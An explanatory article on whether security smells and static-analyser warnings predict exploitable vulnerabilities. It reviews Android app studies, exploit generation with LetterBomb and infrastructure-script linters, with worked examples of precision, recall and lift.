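# Security smells as predictors of exploitable vulnerabilities, and their use in auditing AI-generated code

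## What is a security smell, and what would it have to predict?

A security smell is a recurring pattern in source code that may indicate a security flaw and calls for a closer look. Examples include a password typed directly into a program and a download over an unencrypted connection. Neither proves that anything is wrong, since the password may open an empty test database. Static analysers, or scanners, look for such patterns by examining code without running it. Each place that a scanner reports is called a warning.

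Whether the number of warnings in a codebase can be trusted as a measure of danger depends on what it is supposed to predict. The count is appealing because a scanner can cover a whole codebase overnight, whereas finding out whether an attacker could use a single suspect line takes a person who understands the program. It is even more appealing now that language models write code in volumes that nobody reads line by line.

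### From code smells to security smells

The smell metaphor began in programming style. Kent Beck, a software developer, coined the term "code smell", and *Refactoring*, his 1999 book with Martin Fowler, made it popular (Bergmann, 2026, *Code smells, explained*). Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, and Fowler wanted a way to tell programmers when to start. In their chapter on smells, Beck and Fowler list structures such as duplicated code, long functions and mysterious names, which in their experience suggest that code needs reorganising. They decline to give thresholds, writing that no set of metrics "rivals informed human intuition" and that readers must develop their own sense of how many lines are too many.

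C2 Wiki's *Code Smell*, a page that programmers last edited in 2006, also describes a smell as a hint and "not a certainty". Even a good idiom can be called a smell simply because people often misuse it. The term originally meant a prompt for judgement, and nobody attached an error rate to it.

*Security Smells in Android* (Ghafari, Gadient and Nierstrasz, 2017) applied the idea to security. It defined security code smells as symptoms that "signal the prospect of a security vulnerability", and drew 28 of them from earlier research on Android apps. For each smell, it described the problem, the symptom to look for and a safer alternative. Some of the symptoms are narrow, such as a setting that leaves debugging switched on in a released app. Others match a lot of ordinary software. For example, the symptom for "native code", meaning code compiled for the device's processor, is just that the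 app contains some.

Two years later, *The Seven Sins* (Rahman, Parnin and Williams, 2019) applied the term to infrastructure scripts, the files of instructions companies use to set up servers automatically. It defined security smells as "recurring coding patterns that are indicative of security weakness". A follow-up, *Security Smells in Ansible and Chef Scripts* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2019), kept that definition for two more scripting languages and linked the smells to a public catalogue of weaknesses. One of its examples is a script that installs a web server with "gpgcheck" set to "no", so the installer does not verify what it has downloaded, a mistake listed in the catalogue.

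In the Android definition, a smell points towards a vulnerability, whereas in the infrastructure definition it points towards a weakness, which is a step further from harm. *IntelliSA* (Mei and Fu, 2026) describes a vulnerability as an exploitable flaw that causes tangible harm, and a smell as a sign of risk that does not specify how anyone would exploit it. One of the nine smells it covers is the "suspicious comment", a note such as TODO or FIXME that a programmer left in the code. An attacker cannot exploit a comment, which at most marks a spot where the programmer knew that something was unfinished.

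### Weakness, vulnerability, CVE

A weakness is a general kind of mistake. MITRE, a non-profit organisation, gives each kind a number in its catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). The catalogue's introduction, *About CWE*, describes a weakness as a condition that "under certain circumstances, could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". Usage varies among official sources. NIST, the US standards institute, lists several definitions in its glossary entry for *weakness*. One equates weaknesses with poor coding practices, which is close to a smell, and another requires a fault type "that can be exploited", which is close to a vulnerability.

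A vulnerability is a specific flaw in a specific program. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define it as "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product that can be exploited", resulting in harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Behaviour with no security impact should not count. Once a vulnerability becomes public, it can receive an entry, also called a CVE, in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list. OpenSSF's glossary page *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* gives SQL injection, numbered CWE-89, as an example of a weakness. Programs use SQL to send commands to databases, and injection means that outside text becomes part of the command. If researchers find and publish such a flaw in one company's web shop software, that flaw gets its own CVE number.

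A vulnerability is exploitable if a working attack is possible, and exploited once attackers have carried one out. *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines exploitability as how easily an attacker can take advantage of a flaw. CISA does not consider exploitability when deciding whether to add a vulnerability to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. It requires reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code against a system without the owner's permission. Failed attempts and attacks on decoy machines count, but scanning and researchers' demonstrations that an attack would work do not.

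Attackers exploit few vulnerabilities. *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), from the security firm VulnCheck, counted 495 CVEs with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. That is 1.4% of the number of CVEs published, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Evidence of an attack can surface long after publication, so the ratio is only roughly the share of new vulnerabilities that attackers use. Even a smell that predicted vulnerabilities perfectly would be of little use for predicting which of them anyone will attack.

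### How a scanner decides

*Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) surveys 246 static analysers from the research literature. Forty of them use pattern matching. The crudest form searches the program's text with a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings. The Android tool of Ghafari and colleagues worked largely in this way. A more careful form applies its rules to a syntax tree, a parsed version of the program in which every function call, variable and constant is labelled. The most common technique, used by 169 analysers, is data-flow analysis, which follows values through the program.

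A small example shows what each technique can and cannot do. Suppose a web shop looks up an order by joining a fixed piece of SQL to a value called `x`:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = " + x)
```

The value might come from any of three places:

```python
x = "1042"                         # a constant in the program
x = str(int(request.args["id"]))   # a visitor's input, forced to be a whole number
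x = request.args["id"]             # a visitor's input, exactly as sent
```

With the constant, the database receives the same command every time, so no outsider can influence it. In the second version, the visitor chooses the value, but only a whole number can reach the query because the conversion fails on anything else. Only the third version is vulnerable to SQL injection, because whatever the visitor sends becomes part of the command and the database can't distinguish it from the programmer's SQL.

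A text rule that looks for `execute`, a quoted string and a plus sign flags all three cases. Refining the rule for that line would not help, because the line is identical in each case. The rule would also flag the line inside a comment, where it does nothing, and would miss the concatenation if the programmer had built the query one line earlier. A syntax-tree rule ignores comments, because they are not part of the program's structure, and handles odd spacing and line breaks. But if it inspects only the call itself, it still flags all three, because each call contains the same variable joined to a string.

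Taint analysis, a form of data-flow analysis, starts from three lists. Sources are places where untrusted data enters, such as `request.args`. Sinks are operations that untrusted data could make harmful, such as `execute`. Sanitisers are steps that make data safe for a particular sink, such as conversion to a whole number. The analyser marks everything from a source as tainted, carries the mark through assignments and function calls, removes it at a sanitiser, and warns if a tainted value reaches a sink. Only the third version produces a warning, because the constant is never marked and the validated number loses its mark before it reaches the sink.

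The Android catalogue's entry for SQL injection illustrates the gap between the methods. It gives the symptom as input from untrustworthy sources reaching the database without proper validation. A search for strings cannot establish where data comes from or what happens to it on the way. SQL injection was not among the ten smells that Ghafari and colleagues' tool looked for.

Tracing data can also produce errors. If the shop's programmers had written their own validation function and the analyser's list of sanitisers did not include it, the second version would trigger a false warning. If the source were missing from the analyser's list of sources, the third version would pass without a warning. Values also pass between functions, but 53 of the analysers in the survey by Hermann and colleagues follow data only within a single function, so they must ignore or approximate what happens in the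 others. Papers in the survey acknowledge approximation more often than any other limitation. For example, an analyser may mark a whole array as tainted once one tainted value has been stored in it.

Even a correct trace does not show that an attack is possible. Hermann and colleagues describe a warning about unsanitised input in an SQL query on a path the program can never reach. The warning is accurate, but nobody can exploit the flaw. Only 11.8% of the papers they reviewed reported finding an exploitable vulnerability. That figure mostly reflects how seldom researchers check, because the other 88.2% includes papers whose researchers never attempted an attack.

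### Counting warnings and counting flaws

Six measures recur in this literature, and they are easiest to explain with made-up numbers. In a hypothetical project of 1,000 files and 200,000 lines, 20 files contain a vulnerability. A scanner gives 400 warnings for a certain smell, spread across 100 files, and 10 of those files are vulnerable.

- The **base rate** is the share of all files that are vulnerable, before anyone looks at a warning: 2%.
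- The **prevalence** of the smell is the share of files that contain it: 10%.
- The **warning density** is the number of warnings per thousand lines of code: 2.
- **Precision** is the share of warnings that are correct. If each flagged file counts as one warning, and "correct" means that the file is vulnerable, it is 10%.
- **Recall** is the share of the real flaws that the scanner reports: 10 out of 20, or 50%.
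- **Lift** is how many times likelier a flagged file is to be vulnerable than an average file: 10% divided by 2%, or 5.

The same scanner looks poor or useful depending on the measure. Nine in ten of the files it flags are false alarms, but a reviewer who starts with the flagged files will find vulnerable ones five times as often as one who picks files at random.

Lift also has a ceiling. Written out, the two ways of calculating it are

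lift = precision ÷ base rate = recall ÷ prevalence.

Recall cannot exceed 1, so lift cannot exceed 1 divided by the smell's prevalence. A smell found in nearly all code therefore does little to distinguish vulnerable code from the rest. Ghafari and colleagues found one of their smells in 85% of apps. Even if every vulnerable app had that smell, an app with it would be only about 1.18 times as likely as the average app to be vulnerable.

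A scanner's precision on one collection of programs is a poor guide to its precision on another unless the base rate in both is known. Suppose the scanner still catches half of the vulnerable files and wrongly flags about 9% of the sound ones, but only 2 files in 1,000 are vulnerable. Per 1,000 files, it now flags one vulnerable file and about 92 sound ones. Precision has dropped from 10% to about 1%, although the scanner is no worse and the lift is still a little above 5.

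A scanner's precision also depends on what counts as a correct warning. Mei and Fu tested GLITCH, a rule-based scanner for infrastructure scripts, on 80 files that three experts had labelled by hand. It reached 94% recall and 42% precision, meaning that 42% of its warnings matched smells the experts had labelled. One false alarm was a variable called `db_user` with the default value "ironic". The rule for hard-coded secrets flagged it because the name contained "user" and the value was a fixed string, but the value was only a harmless default user name. The test did not measure how many of the flagged lines an attacker could exploit.

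Recall is harder to establish than precision because it requires a list of all the real flaws, including those the scanner missed. No such list exists for most real software. Of the 246 papers that Hermann and colleagues reviewed, 43 reported precision and 39 reported recall, while 182 showed that the tool could find something but gave little more than a count.

### Three claims about what smells predict

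Words such as "signal" and "indicative" can be read as at least three different claims, and papers switch between them with little notice. Evidence for one claim may not support another at all.

**A flagged line is exploitable.** To test this claim about a place in the code, researchers must sample warnings and check whether an attack works against each flagged line, ideally by carrying it out on a test copy of the program. The proportion of warnings that are exploitable is the tool's precision. Most studies use easier tests. Ghafari and colleagues compared their tool's output with their own reading of the apps, and Rahman and colleagues asked developers whether they accepted bug reports about the smells. An expert's view that a line looks risky is weaker evidence than a successful attack. A developer's agreement to change the line is probably weaker again, because developers tidy code for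 many reasons.

**A file or change (a set of edits that a programmer submits together) is more likely to be vulnerable if it has warnings.** The warning need not point at the flaw, so this claim can hold even if almost every individual warning is a false alarm. The C2 Wiki page mentions an early study in which scanners looked for redundant operations, such as assigning a variable to itself. The redundancies were sometimes errors themselves, but a file that contained them was also more likely to contain other, unrelated errors. A plausible reason is that a hurried or confused programmer tends to produce both.

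Testing whether security smells predict vulnerabilities requires a set of files with known vulnerabilities, a comparison set with no known vulnerabilities, and warnings counted before anyone fixed the flaws. Longer files have more room for both warnings and vulnerabilities, so if warnings don't help predict vulnerabilities among files of equal length, reviewers could do as well by sorting files by length. Files in the comparison set may also contain vulnerabilities that nobody has found.

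**A project whose warnings rise will later have more vulnerabilities reported.** Of the three claims, only this one would make warnings a leading indicator in the strict sense, which is a measure whose changes precede and help predict changes in the outcome. Because the claim is about change over time, a snapshot of many projects on one date cannot support it, however strong the correlation. Such a snapshot can show that projects with many warnings also have many vulnerabilities, but not which came first or what to expect of a single project when its warning count rises.

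The test requires measuring the same projects repeatedly with the same scanner and rules, because an update that adds rules can raise the warning count even if the code hasn't changed. It also requires vulnerability reports from after each measurement, and it has to rule out other explanations for a link between warnings and vulnerabilities. As projects grow, they gain both warnings and flaws. Projects with many past vulnerabilities also tend to have more in future, so warnings are useful predictors only if they improve on a forecast based on the project's own vulnerability history.

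The outcome is also hard to measure, since "vulnerabilities reported" usually means CVEs, and a CVE count depends on people as well as on code. Under the CVE Program's rules, an organisation that assigns entries needs only "reasonable evidence" of a vulnerability, and should lean towards assigning an entry when it cannot decide. Software that was never publicly available should get no entries, which leaves out most of what companies write for their own use. Several products that share the same vulnerable code share a single entry. The rules also cite changing attitudes to unencrypted protocols as a reason why something once acceptable may now count as a vulnerability.

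The number of reported vulnerabilities also depends on how much attention a project gets. A popular project attracts researchers, who find and report flaws that would have stayed hidden in an obscure one. Some of those researchers start from scanner warnings, so more warnings can lead to more reports even if the software is no more dangerous than before.

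## When people checked flagged Android apps by hand, how many warnings pointed to real risks?

In two studies, researchers at the University of Bern ran a scanner over a large collection of Android apps and then read some of the flagged code. In the first, they agreed with the scanner about nine times out of ten. In the second, the more experienced of two reviewers judged 5.3% of the reported smells to be critical and could not rule out a risk in another 38.5%. The researchers did not try to attack the apps in either study. A group in California attacked flagged apps and succeeded with about one in ten.

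### The first check: 160 apps

Ghafari and colleagues took 28 smells from earlier research, each with a description of what could go wrong but no measurement of how often it does. In the doctoral thesis *The Dilemma of Security Smells and How to Escape It* (2022), which retells both Bern studies, Gadient explained that the researchers wrote detection rules for only ten of the smells because some of the others needed more context than a simple tool could supply.

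The team drew a random sample of apps from Google's app store and dropped those it could no longer reach, which left about 46,000. The tool converted each app's compiled code into readable text and searched it for the patterns. Only 9% of the apps had none of the ten smells, and more than half had at least three different ones.

The table shows the share of apps with each smell and how often the team's manual check agreed with the tool. The last column shows each smell's maximum possible lift, which is 1 divided by the share of apps with the smell.

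| Smell | What it involves | Share of apps | Agreement | Highest possible lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSS-like code injection | A browser window inside the app runs scripts from outside content | 85% | 100% | 1.2 |
| Dynamic code loading | The app loads further code while running | 61% | 100% | 1.6 |
| Custom scheme channel | The app registers its own type of link | 44% | 100% | 2.3 |
| Unique hardware identifier | The app reads a permanent device number | 41% | 100% | 2.4 |
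| Improper certificate validation | The app does its own, weaker check of a server's identity | 36% | 80% | 2.8 |
| Broken WebView sandbox | Scripts in a web page can call the app's functions | 33% | 100% | 3.0 |
| Insecure network protocol | The app opens unencrypted connections | 12% | 80% | 8.0 |
| Header attachment | The app puts private data in the headers of web requests | 11% | 60% | 8.7 |
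| Exposed clipboard | The app uses the shared clipboard | 10% | over 90% | 9.8 |
| Debuggable release | The published app has debugging switched on | 0.8% | 100% | 123 |

The two most common smells have low ceilings, so their absence might be more informative than their presence. If every vulnerable app ran outside scripts in a browser window, a reviewer could safely skip the apps that did not, but that would remove only 15% of the work. A debuggable release has a far higher ceiling because it is rare. The study had no independent list of vulnerable apps, so it is unknown whether any of the ten smells comes near its ceiling.

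Some warnings were false alarms because the app used an unencrypted protocol only to load files already on the phone, which is normal in certain development frameworks. Other flagged apps had replaced Android's certificate check with their own code, which turned out to be secure. Warnings about header attachment were the least accurate because the tool could not tell private data in a header, such as a password, from harmless data, such as the app's preferred language.

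Ghafari and colleagues report inspecting 20 apps for each of ten smells, which would make 200, but they give the total as 160. Gadient repeats both numbers in the thesis without explaining the difference. Perhaps some apps were inspected for more than one smell.

Even with 20 apps for each smell, perfect agreement proves less than it seems to. If a rule is right with probability *p*, the chance that it is right 20 times in a row is *p*²⁰. For a rule that is right 95% of the time, that chance is about 36%, so a rule with a real error rate of one in twenty would often get a spotless result. The usual 95% confidence interval sets its lower limit at the value of *p* for which the chance falls to 2.5%:

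*p*²⁰ = 0.025, so *p* = 0.025^(1/20) ≈ 0.83.

A rule that is wrong one time in six could still agree with the manual check in all 20 apps. The tool found the most common smell in about 39,000 apps, so the difference between 100% and 83% agreement is about 6,600 apps. The other results are even less certain. For agreement in 16 of 20 apps (80%), the confidence interval is 56% to 94%. For header attachment, with agreement in 12 of 20, it is 36% to 81%.

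The agreement between the reviewers and the tool is hard to interpret, and a bigger sample would not have changed that. For some smells, the reviewers could hardly have disagreed with the tool. To check whether an app has debugging switched on, for example, a person opens the configuration file and sees the same line that the tool matched. For other smells, the reviewers had to make a judgement about risk, and they were the same people who had defined the smells and built the tool. Ghafari and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the results.

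They nevertheless conclude that the smells are a good indicator of vulnerabilities, which they define as security issues that compromise the user's security and privacy. The reviewers' full agreement on the most common smell seems more likely to mean that an attacker who controlled the incoming content could run scripts than that roughly 85% of the apps actually let an attacker inject code. The study did not test whether anyone could gain that control in a given app.

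### The second check: two reviewers and three possible answers

In 2018 the group studied intents, the messages that Android apps and their components send one another. An explicit intent names its recipient, while an implicit intent only describes a task, such as sending an email, and Android looks for an app that offers to do it. A malicious app can offer to do the task and read the message, or send forged messages to apps that accept them from anyone.

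In *Security Code Smells in Android ICC*, Gadient, Ghafari and colleagues described twelve security smells in communication between Android app components, drawn from 53 papers and two collections of test cases. They added rules for detecting these smells to Android Lint, the checker built into Google's programming environment for Android. The rules examined syntax trees rather than plain text, but did not follow data from one function to another. The team ran them on 732 open-source apps, most of them hosted on GitHub.

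One smell appeared in 729 of the 732 apps. It concerns "task affinity", a setting that controls which screens Android groups together. A malicious app can use this setting to put its own screen in front of a real one. Android's default leaves apps exposed, and the tool flags every app whose developers have not changed it. Because almost every app has this smell, an app with it can be at most 732/729, or about 1.004, times as likely to be vulnerable as the average app. It was the only kind of smell the tool found in about 70% of the apps, so a total that includes it mostly reflects developers leaving the default unchanged.

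Two reviewers manually checked the 100 apps with the most smells. One was a senior developer who had more than five years' experience in mobile apps and their security and had co-authored the study. The other was a junior developer from outside the research team with less than two years' experience. They first checked whether each reported smell matched its definition, and then whether it indicated a vulnerability.

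For most smells, the tool was good at flagging code that matched the smell's definition, which is a narrower test than whether the code posed a real risk. To find out what the tool had missed, the reviewers also examined 7,241 places in the code that it had not reported, and found smells in nearly 120 of them, or about 1.7%. Gadient and colleagues call this encouraging, but the 1.7% is a share of the unreported places, most of which had nothing wrong with them, rather than a share of the real smells. How serious the misses are depends on recall, the share of real smells that the tool found.

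On the question of vulnerability, the reviewers could answer yes, uncertain or no:

- "Yes" meant a critical risk, such as sending a user's password over the network in plain text.
- "Uncertain" meant a risk that might exist but was hard to establish by reading, for example because an attack would need other conditions to hold.
- "No" meant that an attack was not possible, either because no user information was involved or because the reviewer considered the protection sufficient.

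The senior reviewer answered yes for 5.3% of the smells and uncertain for 38.5%, and judged the other 56% or so harmless. In the results of *Security Code Smells in Android ICC* (2018), Gadient and colleagues correctly describe the sum of the first two figures, 43.8%, as the share of smells that could lead to vulnerabilities. In the conclusion, however, they describe it as the share that "in fact represent vulnerabilities", and Gadient used the same wording in the thesis four years later.

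The data do not support the stronger wording, because most of the 43.8% are warnings that an experienced reviewer examined and could not decide on. If the reviewer was right about the rest, between 5.3% and 43.8% of the warnings pointed to a vulnerability, and the study provides no way to narrow that range. The team probably raised the figures by telling both reviewers to treat any user data as sensitive, since it might be sensitive when the app runs. That is a sensible precaution for an audit, but it counts harmless data as a reason for concern.

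An earlier bachelor thesis by another co-author, *Security in Android ICC* (Frischknecht, 2018), describes what seems to be the same check but reports that about 48% of the smells represented vulnerabilities. Frischknecht combined the two reviewers' findings to decide what was correct, so one reviewer's opinion was apparently enough. The later percentages use only the senior reviewer's judgements, which may explain part of the difference.

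### Where the reviewers disagreed

The two reviewers saw roughly the same level of risk in some smells, including a kind of broadcast that stays available after delivery. They differed widely on three others.

For apps that registered their own type of link, the senior reviewer considered Android's predefined link types fairly harmless, while the junior reviewer marked them as uncertain. For messages sent without a named recipient or a required permission, the junior reviewer often could not work out what an attacker might do and again chose uncertain. For browser windows that don't restrict which pages they open, the junior reviewer refused to call any app's home-made protection safe, whereas the senior reviewer accepted many. One of the apps was a tool for testing network security, which needed to open insecure pages.

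The junior reviewer was not always more cautious, and judged fewer cases harmful than the senior reviewer did for two smells, one of them task affinity. Gadient and colleagues treat the senior reviewer's answers as more accurate and conclude that Android's messaging system overwhelms inexperienced developers. That may well be true, but the study had no third source, such as a test on a running app, to show which reviewer was right. The disagreement also affects the other results, because if two people given the same explanation of each smell reach different answers about the same line, a precision figure based on one person's answers depends on that person's temperament as well as the scanner's quality.

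Even a careful reader can struggle to assess the browser-window smell. An app may contain a list of websites it will open. According to Frischknecht, the tool raised false alarms because it could not detect that such a list made the app safer. Gadient and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which the tool missed lists that did not work. Both errors occurred because the tool could not assess how well an app checked websites against its list. A person can, but has to understand the code that performs the check and sometimes the websites it is meant to allow.

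### A few smells produced most of the critical cases

Two of the twelve smells accounted for more than 72% of the critical cases. One was a component that accepts broadcast messages from any app without requiring a permission. The other was an implicit "pending intent", a message that lets its holder act later with the sender's identity and permissions. Because it doesn't specify a recipient, any app can intercept it.

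The rule for what the team calls an "unauthorized intent" produced 77% of the smells judged harmless. It flags implicit messages that require no permission. Many apps send such messages for everyday purposes, and the messages often contain nothing private.

These figures show that a total count can hide large differences in risk. Switching off the unauthorized-intent rule would have removed about three quarters of the false alarms and fewer than 28% of the critical cases. An app with ten unprotected pending intents would have the same count as an app with ten requests to open an email program, but on this evidence the first deserves far more attention. Weighting the smells by how often reviewers found them critical would help, although the weights would reflect the reviewers' uncertainty.

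The percentages may also not hold for apps in general, because the 100 apps the reviewers read had on average a little over three kinds of smell, compared with about 1.4 across all 732. In a typical app, the tool found only the task-affinity default and neither of the two smells behind most of the critical cases. The share of critical warnings could therefore be lower in ordinary apps, but nobody checked a random sample to find out.

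### Agreement between two scanners

Gadient and colleagues also compared the number of smells in each app with the number of security warnings from Android Lint, which cover problems such as passwords in the code and badly configured encryption. The two counts had a correlation of 0.72, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The team took this as a sign that their new rules were closely related to Lint's existing ones.

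That is a fair reading, but the correlation is not evidence that either set of warnings predicts vulnerabilities, because nobody had established which apps were vulnerable. The paper's charts still label the 100 apps with the most smells "most vulnerable" and those with the fewest "least vulnerable".

Two counts can rise together because both depend on something else. In the study, the 100 apps with the most smells had over four times as many warnings about message text as the 100 with the fewest. The team found that the cause was mostly mistakes in translation files, including spelling errors. Apps with many smells tended to come in several languages, while apps with few smells rarely did. Missing translations do not make an app insecure. More likely, larger and more ambitious apps have more smells and more warnings. Larger projects in the study tended to have more kinds of smell, and many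 of the updates that changed an app's smells added features, such as sharing data with other apps.

Frischknecht's thesis reports the correlations between all of Lint's categories. Warnings about correctness and performance had a correlation of 0.73, slightly higher than the 0.72 between the two kinds of security warning. But the new smells had a correlation of 0.29 or less with every non-security category, so app size is unlikely to fully explain the 0.72. Developers who neglect one kind of security check may neglect others too, but an app can lack many checks without being exploitable.

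### Building an attack instead of judging a risk

Garcia, Hammad and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Generation of Inter-Component Communication Exploits for Android Applications*, tested flagged apps by attacking them. Their system, LetterBomb, looked for three flaws in how apps handle incoming messages, called intents. The first lets a message crash the app because the code never checks for a missing value. The second lets a message open a page of the attacker's choice in the app's browser window. The third lets a message load part of the app that should be out of reach, such as the main screen behind a login.

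LetterBomb first runs a static analyser that deliberately flags too much. It then works backwards through the program from each flagged statement, collecting the conditions a message must meet to reach that statement. A solver looks for a message that meets all of these conditions. LetterBomb sends that message to the app on an emulated phone, where added probes record whether the intended harm occurred.

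Garcia and colleagues express the goal as finding an input that satisfies

π_bug ∧ π_exploit.

The first term stands for the conditions under which the program reaches its unsafe state, the second stands for the attacker's purpose and the evidence that it was achieved, and the symbol between them means "and". A person reading flagged code usually checks part of the first term and imagines the second. In the paper's example, an app takes a web address from an incoming message, which any reviewer would find suspicious. But the app uses the address only if the message also asks for a certain type of advertisement, has a valid expiry time and meets two further conditions. Real programs can have many more conditions, and some combinations of them are impossible.

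A working attack leaves much less room for opinion. *Static Detection and Automatic Exploitation of Intent* justifies building attacks automatically on the grounds that they prove an app is vulnerable and so reduce the risk of false alarms.

The analyser flagged 835 apps in a random set of 10,000 from Google's store, counting an app once for each type of flaw. LetterBomb's success depended heavily on the flaw:

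| Flaw | Apps flagged | Apps exploited | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message crashes the app | 750 | 54 | 7% |
| Message chooses the page in a browser window | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Message loads a protected part of the app | 52 | 3 | 6% |
| All three | 835 | 82 | 10% |

LetterBomb could not turn 96% of the warnings about crashes, 73% of those about protected parts and 24% of those about browser windows into attacks, counting flagged places in the code instead of apps. The analyser that produced these warnings already traced data from incoming messages to risky operations, so it was considerably more careful than a text search.

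LetterBomb exploited about 10% of the flagged apps, though the Bern team's *Security Code Smells in Android ICC* puts the figure at more than 21%. The higher figure seems to come from dividing LetterBomb's 181 exploits by the 835 flagged apps. That overstates the share because one app can yield many exploits, and the three apps in the table's third row yielded 52 between them.

This 10% and the Bern reviewers' 5.3% are not comparable measures of how good the scanners were. The flaws were different, the Bern figure counts individual smells instead of apps, and the Bern reviewers read apps chosen for having many smells. Some exploited flaws may also be minor. In 54 of the 82 cases the attack crashed the app, which is a nuisance but may expose no data. The Bern reviewers reserved "yes" for critical risks, so some of LetterBomb's successes might not have met their standard.

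Ghafari and colleagues found the browser-window smell in 85% of their apps, and their manual check agreed with the tool every time. Garcia and colleagues looked for one specific attack, in which another app on the phone supplies the address that the browser window opens. They flagged it in 33 of 10,000 apps and made it work in 25. Attackers can also deliver harmful content through a hacked website or an intercepted connection, among other ways, so the true number of vulnerable apps was surely higher than 25. Still, the gap between 85% and 0.25% suggests that a pattern that makes an attack conceivable is far more common than a particular attack that works.

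### What a failed attack leaves open

An exploit generator can miss real risks, whereas a cautious reviewer tends to count harmless code as risky. If the generator succeeds, the risk is almost certainly real, but if it fails, it may only have tried the wrong attack. Garcia and colleagues counted flagged places they could not exploit as false positives, and defended this by checking how accurately their generator, LetterBomb, works out the messages it needs. They spent about a year reading more than 4,200 program paths in five apps, and found that LetterBomb was right for at least 96% of the paths in each app.

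That is strong evidence for one stage of the process, but it does not cover the stage in which the system runs the attack and looks for the result. LetterBomb waited three seconds after each message before stopping the app, and it recognised a browser attack only if the page finished loading, so a slow page could have counted as a failure. *Assessing the Security of Inter-App Communications in Android through Reinforcement Learning* describes RONIN, a system that targets the same three flaws and learns by trial and error which messages to send. The paper reports that RONIN exploited more vulnerabilities than state-of-the-art tools did. If a better attacker finds more, an exploit rate is best read as a minimum for the flaws it covers.

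A manual review gives no such minimum, because reviewers can overrate a risk when they cannot see that the app only ever handles harmless data. They can also underrate one when the danger depends on another app or a server they have not examined. Asking a project's maintainers, as some studies of infrastructure scripts did, at least involves people who know the software. For many smells, human judgement is the only practical option. LetterBomb needed a purpose-built test of success for each of its three flaws, and it is hard to define a successful attack on a smell such as "reads a permanent device number".

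Gadient later tried to connect smells with attacks on a larger scale. The thesis compares 51 security smells from mobile apps and their servers with 192 categories of attack (9,792 combinations) to identify which smells could enable which attacks. Gadient did the classification alone and called for others to review it. Gadient also recommended comparing the results with real attacks, using data from CVE entries, because a close match between a smell and a type of attack "does not necessarily mean that there is any practical relevance".

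## Do insecure patterns in infrastructure scripts reach the systems they configure?

One study of a large collection of infrastructure scripts found that roughly half of the insecure patterns flagged by a simple scanner fed into a setting that the scripts apply to a server. The study did not test whether an attacker could exploit any of these patterns. Estimates of how often the scanner's warnings are correct range from 26% to 99%, and much of the spread seems to come from who judged the warnings and by what standard.

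### Setting up servers by script

Infrastructure as code is the practice of setting up computers with scripts instead of by hand. The scripts specify which programs, accounts and settings a company's servers should have, and a tool such as Puppet, Ansible or Chef puts them in place. *GLITCH* (Saavedra and Ferreira, 2022) cites Intercontinental Exchange, which maintains 75% of its 20,000 servers this way. A bad line in a script can affect every server that the script configures.

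Ansible and Chef scripts list steps to carry out in order. A Puppet script describes the desired result, and Puppet changes whatever differs from it. Here is a made-up example:

```puppet
$db_password = 'winter2019'

mysql::db { 'orders':
  user     => 'shop',
  password => $db_password,
}
```

The block in braces is a resource, the unit through which Puppet changes a server. This one creates a database called "orders". Its attributes, `user` and `password`, hold the settings. The password on the first line affects the server only because the resource uses it. Without the resource, anyone with access to the script could still read the password, but it would not open this database.

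### What maintainers said about the smells

Rahman and colleagues read 1,726 Puppet scripts and derived seven security smells:

- a hard-coded secret, such as a password or key
- an empty password
- an administrator account as the default user
- a web address without encryption
- a weak cryptographic algorithm
- a service that accepts connections from any network address
- a suspicious comment, such as "TODO"

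SLIC, a scanner built to find security smells, flagged 21,201 of them in 15,232 infrastructure scripts, including 1,326 hard-coded passwords. The smells stayed in the code for a median of 20 months, which may mean that developers didn't notice them or didn't consider them a problem.

Rahman and colleagues added two smells for Ansible and Chef, a download without an integrity check and a case statement with no default for unexpected input. Their second scanner, SLAC, found 46,600 smells in 50,323 scripts. *Security smells in infrastructure as code* (War, 2025) later expanded the list of smells beyond the original seven.

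In each study, the team reported 1,000 randomly chosen smells to the projects' maintainers. The Puppet maintainers answered 212 reports and agreed with 148 of them (70%). The Ansible and Chef maintainers answered 94 and agreed with 65 (69%). Most reports got no answer, so maintainers explicitly confirmed 15% of all the reported Puppet smells and 6.5% of the Ansible and Chef smells.

### SLIC's precision on new projects

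The original paper on SLIC, a linter (a lightweight scanner), gave the tool's precision as 99%. *Leveraging Practitioners' Feedback to Improve a Security Linter* (Reis, Abreu and colleagues, 2022) reports that this figure rested on 58 warnings. In conference slides, Reis (2022) calls the test set an "oracle", meaning a collection with known answers.

Reis and colleagues ran SLIC on 34,574 Puppet scripts from other projects and got 31,990 warnings, about 70% of them for hard-coded secrets. Two doctoral students on the team then judged 502 warnings. They drew 250 in proportion to how common each kind of warning was, and found a precision of 64%. They drew the other 252 evenly, 36 for each smell, and found 55%. The even sample scored lower because it gave more weight to rare smells and to the error-prone warnings about comments and web addresses. Weighting its results by how common each smell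 is gives about 62%, close to the first sample's 64%.

Many errors came from matching words without considering how they were used. SLIC treated any mention of "md5" as weak encryption, even in a variable holding a checksum for detecting damaged files. It also reported a hard-coded secret where a script was checking whether a list contained a certain entry.

The students did not know the projects, so the team also asked the maintainers. They ran SLIC on 287 repositories that had been active in 2020 and filed 228 issues covering 1,975 warnings. Maintainers answered 51 issues, but only 33 answers were clear enough to use. Those 33 covered 298 warnings, and the maintainers confirmed 83 of them (28%). They confirmed 39% of the hard-coded secrets and only one of 73 unencrypted web addresses.

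How far does the missing 85% of warnings weaken the result? If *c* is the unknown share of correct warnings among the other 1,677, precision across all 1,975 is

(83 + 1,677*c*) ÷ 1,975.

That could be anywhere from 4%, if none of them was correct, to 89%, if all were. The 28% figure could be biased in either direction. Maintainers who felt that an automated report had wasted their time may have been more likely to reply, which would make the figure too low. But the team discarded curt responses such as a thumbs-down, which were probably rejections, and that would make it too high.

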